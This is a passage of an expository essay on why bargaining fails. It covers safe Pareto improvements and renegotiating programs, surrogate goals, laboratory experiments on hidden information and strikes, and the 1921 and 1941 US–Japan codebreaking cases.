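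Layers help if the last one settles the matter peacefully. If the players have committed to tossing a fair coin for the whole $100 when their demands clash, both will still demand $60, but each will get $50 on average and they will never fight. However, they must agree on the coin toss in advance, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy that does not require the two sides to agree on a fair deal. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. In a safe Pareto improvement, the two sides change how they bargain so that neither does worse than it would have without the change, whatever each had originally planned to do. For example, two countries could replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each the same odds of winning as the war would, like the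 princes' coin toss for the throne.

Many such changes are usually possible, and agents may disagree about which to adopt. One side may want to replace war with a lottery, while the other may prefer a settlement in its own favour. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore asked what agents would accept without having to agree on a particular change.

They designed programs that renegotiate before a clash takes effect. Suppose A and B have both submitted programs that demand $60. The programs then proceed as follows:

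1. Each program works out that their demands would lead to a fight worth $30 to each side.
2. Each lists the outcomes that it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both sides as fighting. A's list includes outcomes in which B gets up to $40, and B's list includes outcomes in which A gets up to $40.
3. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. Here, each gets $40 and the last $20 goes to nobody. If the lists don't overlap, the fight goes ahead.

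A gives up nothing by making this offer. If B's program would accept an outcome that gives A $60, the overlap includes that outcome and A still gets $60. If A also offered B $50, B might hold out for more even if it would have settled for $40. A's list can also depend on B's program, so A can limit the $40 outcome to cases where A would otherwise have done worse.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can expect to do at least as well with a program of this kind as with the one it would otherwise use. If all players use such programs, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the demand game that minimum is $40, since the efficient outcomes are $60/$40, $50/$50 and $40/$60.

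Letting the programs renegotiate repeatedly doesn't raise this minimum. If each side expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, each will make only tiny concessions until then, and both may end up with barely more than $40.

### When the guarantee applies

The result assumes that players know each other's payoffs, read each other's programs exactly and are bound by their own. It also depends on some less obvious assumptions:

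- Each player is certain that the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. In particular, they must not respond to its extra offers by withdrawing outcomes that it would have preferred.
- The programs share a rule for choosing from the overlap. Adding outcomes that are better for everyone must never lead the rule to choose one that is worse for someone.
- Players that expect to do equally well with or without the extra offers include them.
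- Outcomes between the original ones are available. In the demand game, A and B must be able to take $40 each and leave the rest.

The first assumption is the hardest to justify because it concerns how other players would respond to programs that a player may never submit. DiGiovanni lists it among the assumptions that still need work. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They find that deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be computationally hard, though efficient methods exist for some cases.

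Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee may be worth little. If A and B can demand any amount up to $100, one efficient outcome gives A nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is zero, which is less than the $30 each could get by fighting. The guarantee is valuable when fighting would be worse than giving in completely. For example, if a fight would cost each side $50 and win it nothing, the same minimum of zero would save each side $50.

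### Safer conflict and higher demands

A guarantee can also change what agents demand. In the demand game, suppose the players know in advance how much each will get if their demands clash. In the symmetric equilibrium:

| What each gets after a clash | How often each demands $60 | How often their demands clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 50% | 25% | $45 |
| $35 | 67% | 44% | $43 |
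| $40 | 100% | 100% | $40 |
| $45 | 100% | 100% | $45 |
| $50 | 100% | 100% | $50 |

If the players kept demanding $60 half the time, raising the payoff after a clash from $30 to $40 would increase their average from $45 to $47.50. If they adjust their demands to the higher payoff, their average falls to $40. Players who adjust gain only if the new payoff after a clash is more than $45 each.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, since each player still gets the guaranteed $40, but it means a change is safe only if the agents' original demands stay the same. DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they are insured. He expects agents to take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. One possible condition is that an agent's demands must not depend on whether its counterpart takes part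 or, more strictly, on whether the agent expected it to. It is still unclear which condition agents would require, or how they would verify it.

A surrogate goal is another way to make conflict less harmful. An agent visibly adopts an additional goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of something it really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. In Clifton's example, an AI responds to a threat to simulate clouds as it would to a threat against its overseers' values, although simulating clouds would harm nobody. If the threatener carries out the threat, little is lost. To avoid attracting more threats or larger demands, the AI must be about as willing to give in as it was before adopting the surrogate goal.

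DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the agent could set its demands knowing it had little to lose from the threats they might provoke. An agent that rushed to commit before its rivals might therefore lose the chance to use a surrogate goal.

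## How much conflict comes from hidden information?

In the demand game, two players who knew each other's payoffs still fought a quarter of the time. If most real conflicts start this way, or because one side can't trust the other's promises, reading goals would prevent few of them. Laboratory experiments can help measure how much conflict comes from hidden information, because the experimenter decides what each player knows. There is also historical evidence from a few negotiations in which one government read another's messages.

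### Bargaining over lottery tickets

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) studied what happens when one or both bargainers learn more about the other. Two people at separate computers had to divide the tickets for a lottery. One could win $20 and the other $5, and a player with 60 percent of the tickets had a 60 percent chance of winning their own prize. If they didn't agree in time, neither got anything.

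A player who cares only about their own money wants as many tickets as possible, whatever the prizes are. As Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, standard theory therefore treats this as a game of complete information even if the players don't know each other's prizes. It predicts that they will split the tickets equally and that learning the other's prize will make no difference.

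When the $5 player didn't know the other player's prize, agreements clustered around an equal division of the tickets, worth an average of $10 to the other player and $2.50 to the $5 player. When the $5 player did know, many pairs instead gave that player about 80 percent of the tickets, making each player's share worth about $4 on average.

The players also failed to agree more often in some conditions than in others. In half the games, both players knew who had learned what. In the rest, each knew only that the other might or might not have seen both prizes. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of games that ended without a deal:

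| Who knew both prizes | Players knew who had learned what | Players did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Knowing both prizes did not help the players agree. When the players knew who had learned what, the failure rate was about the same whether both of them knew both prizes or neither did. When they didn't know who had learned what, the failure rate was 8 percent if neither knew both prizes and 26 percent if both did.

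Deals failed most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and didn't know what the other player knew. The $20 player honestly doubted that the other's prize was so small, and the $5 player couldn't tell whether this doubt was a bargaining trick. The failure rate was lower, at 19 percent, when both players knew that only the $5 player had seen both prizes. So it matters whether agents know who can read whom, as well as what they can read.

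Information about the prizes seems to have given players a second idea of what was fair. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes an earlier experiment in which the prizes were chips that could be exchanged for money. When players knew how many chips the other player could win but not what the chips were worth, they still divided the tickets about equally. Players apparently found an argument based on chips less convincing than one based on money.

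Roth and Schoumaker then ran an experiment to try to change what players expected. One player had a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize, and both knew this. Each first played 15 games against a computer that they took for a person. For some pairs, the computer played so that the $40 player came to expect 20 percent of the tickets and the $10 player 80 percent. For others, it played so that both came to expect half. The players then played each other and could see how their opponents had done in recent games. The different expectations lasted and led to different payoffs, although the prizes and rules were the same.

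*Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2018) reports that 10 to 20 percent of games in this line of research ended without a deal, although theory predicts that none should. Many failed because each player favoured whichever division was better for them, equal tickets or equal money. Two agents face the same problem when each commits to a different rule of fairness.

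Deals also fail in experiments without lottery tickets. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had people bargain over a known sum that shrank each time they failed to agree. They often failed, and disagreements continued even after they gained experience.

The players in these experiments knew the sums of money, but not how much the other player would give up to avoid an unfair deal. A $20 player who could see that the other would rather have nothing than accept less than 60 percent of the tickets might have offered 60 percent. So although these results suggest that many bargains would fail even if nothing were hidden, some of the failures that economists record under complete information may come from hidden goals.

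### When only one player knows the sum

In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) had pairs of players bargain over how to divide a sum of money. Only one player knew the sum, while the other knew how likely each possible sum was. They call a failure to agree a strike, and the informed player is like a firm that knows its profits when it bargains with a union.

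Suppose the sum is equally likely to be $2 or $6, and the uninformed player makes a single demand. The larger demand can be worth the risk, as when A didn't know whether B was weak or strong. Demanding just under $6 yields almost $3 on average, so the uninformed player does that, and a strike follows whenever the sum is $2. If the possible sums are $4 and $6, the uninformed player does better by demanding just under $4, and there is no strike.

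The theory that Forsythe and colleagues tested covers any way of bargaining, including free conversation. It calls an arrangement efficient if no other arrangement would be better for the uninformed player and for the informed player at each possible sum, given that the informed player can lie. An efficient arrangement can include strikes if the smaller sum is less than the larger sum multiplied by the probability of the larger sum. In the first case, $2 is less than half of $6, so strikes are possible. In the second, $4 is more than half of $6, so an efficient arrangement has no strikes.

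One study compared games in which a theory of bargaining with hidden information allows strikes with games in which it rules them out. The theory did much to explain when strikes happened, which is good evidence that hidden information causes some bargains to fail. However, players also differed considerably in their altruism and attitudes to risk, which the other player could not see.

Camerer and colleagues extended the experiment to six possible sums. Players had ten seconds to agree and could communicate only through offers visible to both. The theory predicts fewer strikes when the sum is large, because the risk of a strike makes an informed player's claim of a small sum believable.

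For example, suppose the possible sums are again $2 and $6, and the players agree to split equally whatever sum the informed player reports. When the sum is $6, the informed player keeps $3 by reporting it truthfully, or $5 by reporting $2 and paying the other player $1. Lying therefore earns more on average unless at least 40 percent of negotiations fail after a report of $2. If the uninformed player could check the sum, the players could split it equally every time without a strike.

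As predicted, strikes became less common as the sum grew. Players split small sums equally. With large sums, most agreements were close to either an equal split or a fixed payment that would avoid strikes whatever the exact sum was. Players can't split every sum equally and also avoid strikes, because an uninformed player who always wants half gives the informed player a reason to understate the sum.

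Hidden sums did not explain all the strikes. Camerer and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict strikes from the early bargaining in each game. It was about as accurate as a model given only the sum, and combining the two kinds of information predicted strikes better than either alone. The early offers must therefore have contained some information about whether a strike was coming that the sum did not.

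Hidden information may also do less harm when people can talk. According to Camerer and colleagues, when each player has private information, people who talk face to face or exchange messages usually reach agreement more often than theory predicts. If they can make only a single offer, they agree less often, and the theory predicts the results well. Perhaps many people are more honest in conversation than the theory assumes. If so, people lose less trade from being unable to verify each other's values than Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies, although the result might still apply to agents that lie whenever lying benefits them.

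Information about other people's bargains can also reduce conflict. In the experiment reported in *Learning from Strike*, players who could see how earlier negotiations had ended changed their claims and had fewer strikes. But when players cared about fairness, seeing the result of a negotiation but not how the two sides had reached it was not enough to ensure that everyone gained.

### Promises that players could break

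Hidden information and broken promises are hard to separate in real wars, so *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) separated them in a laboratory. Players played the leaders of two countries dividing a prize of 10 points, and each point could earn them 50 cents.

Player A proposes a division of the prize, and player B either accepts it for the time being or starts a war. If B accepts, A becomes stronger, and B can again accept or fight. Each side wins half of the 10-point prize in an early war, while A wins 7 points and B wins 3 in a later one. According to the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, each player also loses 2 points by fighting, so an early war leaves both with 3 points and a later one leaves A with 5 and B with 1.

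If A's first proposal is binding, A can demand 7 points, because B gets 3 whether it accepts or fights. If A can change its demand once it is stronger, it can demand 9, because B will then get only 1 by fighting. B can foresee this, so it should fight early. Both players then get 3 points, although an equal split would have given each 5.

Quek made A's proposal binding in some rounds but not in others. He also told some players the other side's cost of war, while others knew only that it was 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. The theory predicts:

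| | A's proposal is binding | A can change its demand |
|---|---|---|
| Each side knows the other's cost | No war | Certain war |
| Costs are private | Some risk of war | Certain war |

Quek found that conflict was much more common when A could change its demand. When power was shifting, whether the costs were private made no significant difference.

The first result supports Fearon and Powell, because many players fought even though they knew exactly what war would cost the other side. The second is weaker evidence against hidden information than it seems, because when A can change its demand, the theory predicts certain war even without private costs, so adding them can't make war more likely.

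When A's proposal was binding, the costs in the experiment also made war unlikely. An A that doesn't know B's cost does best by demanding 6 or 7 points. Either demand is worth 5.4 to A on average, allowing for the chance that B's cost is low enough that it will fight. But B's cost was always 2, so B should have accepted either demand, and private costs would have caused no wars even if players had behaved exactly as the theory predicts. A better test would have included Bs with costs of 0 or 1.

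Hidden goals could also have caused some of the conflict that Quek attributes to broken promises. The players knew the costs of war but not whether their opponent would keep a promise for its own sake. Suppose A promises B an equal split. If B accepts, it gets 5 points if A is honest and 1 if A isn't. If B fights early, it gets 3. B should therefore accept if it thinks A is at least 50 percent likely to be honest. Some players in B's position may have attacked an honest A because they couldn't tell it was honest.

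In a later round, Quek tested whether people fight more when they have little time to negotiate. Everyone knew the costs, and A's advantage in war began after either 30 or 60 seconds. The theory predicts peace in both cases, because A can make an acceptable offer before then and B has no reason to wait. But 88 percent of pairs fought in the 30-second version and 56 percent in the 60-second version.

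Only 35 pairs played, once each, and Quek calls the result preliminary. If it holds up, haste makes conflict more likely. The result also shows that more than half of pairs can fight even when they know each other's costs and have time to reach a deal that would leave both better off. Neither hidden costs nor the usual theory of commitment problems explains this.

### How far Japan would give way in 1921

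The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 shows how learning the other side's minimum can change the terms of a deal. The United States proposed limiting Japan's battleship fleet to 60 percent of the size of its own, while Japan wanted 70 percent. American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. In late November, they learned that the delegates could fall back to 65 percent, and as a last resort to 60 percent if they won limits on fortifications in the Pacific.

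The American negotiators held out for 60 percent and got it. The treaty also limited fortifications on many Pacific islands, and Japan kept a new battleship that the Americans had wanted it to scrap. The outcome was therefore close to the least Japan's government had authorised its delegates to accept.

This resembles the bargaining example in which A learns that B is weak and offers 0.2 instead of 0.45. Reading gave the side that could do it better terms, but the two sides might have reached a deal anyway. Ten percentage points of the American fleet was roughly 50,000 tons, which mattered to both navies, but Japan had already decided that it preferred 60 percent to no agreement.

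Even the effect on the terms is uncertain. The United States had proposed 60 percent before it read these telegrams, and might have held firm without them. Yardley, whose memoir later made the story famous, had a reason to emphasise his office's importance. If the Americans had wrongly believed that Japan would never go below 70 percent, they might have conceded more, or the conference might have failed. The telegrams made both outcomes less likely, but we can't tell from a single negotiation which one they prevented.

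Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Knowing what Japan's government would accept in 1921 was little help in predicting what a later one would want.

### Why reading did not prevent war in 1941

In 1941, American officials were again reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In November, they saw Tokyo's instructions for its final offers and its deadline for an agreement. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

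The Americans could learn Japan's negotiating position from the messages, but they could not verify everything its leaders wanted or planned. The messages did not reveal the plan to attack Pearl Harbor, because Tokyo had not told its ambassadors about it.

Even a complete reading of the other side's goals might not have prevented the Pacific War. Quek's historical case draws on translated records of the meetings at which Japan's leaders debated going to war. He read the whole series from July to December 1941, because a few selected quotations can fit almost any theory.

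In July, Japan's leaders accepted that they might have to fight Britain and the United States, but they discussed no specific plan to attack the Americans. An American oil embargo began on 1 August. By September, the leaders were arguing that Japan had to fight soon or lose its chance. The head of the planning board said the stockpile of liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July. Briefing papers predicted that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the next autumn.

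Japan's leaders also feared what the United States would do with its advantage. According to the briefing papers, if Japan made concessions for a temporary peace, a stronger United States was "sure to demand more and more concessions". This is the reasoning of the declining state in the preventive war example. In November, Prime Minister Tojo warned that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it waited.

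The United States could read messages that showed what Japan would accept at the time, but Japan's leaders were worried about what the United States would demand later. Even if American officials had understood Japan's goals perfectly, Japan would not have been reassured. It would have needed to read American goals, and if those had matched its fears, it would have had even more reason to attack.

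Hidden goals may therefore still have mattered in this case. Japan's leaders may have been wrong about how much the Americans would eventually demand. If so, a reliable reading of American goals could have made a temporary concession less frightening to them, though they might still have worried that a future American government would want more.

The United States could also have slowed Japan's decline by lifting the embargo, so the shift in power was partly under American control. Quek concentrates on how the embargo changed the Japanese argument for fighting, and does not try to explain the whole war or why the two governments failed to agree on terms for ending the embargo. The change in the records after August supports him, although officials who already wanted war would also have had reason to stress that time was short.

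A tight deadline also left little time for diplomacy. In November 1941, the foreign minister complained that there was "little room left for diplomatic maneuvering". Quek designed his 30-second experiment to test the effect of this kind of time pressure, and players fought more often when they had less time. But the experiment can't show whether Japan and the United States would have reached an agreement if Japan's oil had lasted longer.

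### Why counting wars is not enough

Choosing cases one at a time can't show how common each cause of war is. Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist causes of war*, extends his historical work to decisions in three wars, but that is still far too few. A list of every war would help more if historians could agree on what caused each one.

Even if they did agree, researchers could not measure the effect of hidden information from such a list alone, because they would also need to study the disputes that did not lead to war. Suppose 10 of 100 disputes ended in war, and in 6 of those wars at least one side had badly misjudged the other's resolve. If governments made equally bad mistakes in 54 of the 90 disputes that ended peacefully, the chance of war was 10 percent with or without a mistake, even though most of the wars involved one.

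Many wars also have more than one cause. A government may attack partly because its rival is growing stronger and partly because it underestimates how hard the rival will fight. If reading the rival's resolve would have stopped the attack, both causes were necessary, and attributing the war to only one would be misleading. The causes can change during a war too. The long civil wars Fearon studied suggest that hidden information rarely explains why fighting continues for many years, but it may explain why some of those wars began.

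Laboratory and historical evidence both support the claim that a side may fight because it expects the other to demand more later, even when a deal would leave both better off. They agree less clearly on the role of hidden information. It helps to explain strikes in laboratory experiments, but the two codebreaking cases show only that reading the other side's messages can change how the sides divide what they are bargaining over, and that it does not always prevent war. In both cases, the reading was secret and covered messages rather than goals, so neither shows what happens when both sides can verify each other's goals and know that they can.

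An experimenter could test this more directly by adding a bonus to Quek's game. A gains 4 points by breaking a promise of an equal split, because it can demand 9 instead of 5. A 5-point bonus for keeping the promise would therefore give A a reason to be honest. The experimenter could give this bonus to some As and let only some Bs see which As had it.

If 30 percent of As had the bonus, a B that couldn't see it would expect 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 points from trusting A. Fighting would give B 3 points, so every pair would go to war. If B could see the bonus, 30 percent of pairs would stay at peace. But if 60 percent of As had the bonus, B would expect 3.4 points from trusting an unknown A, so every pair would start peacefully. If B could see the bonus in that case, it would attack the 40 percent of As without it.
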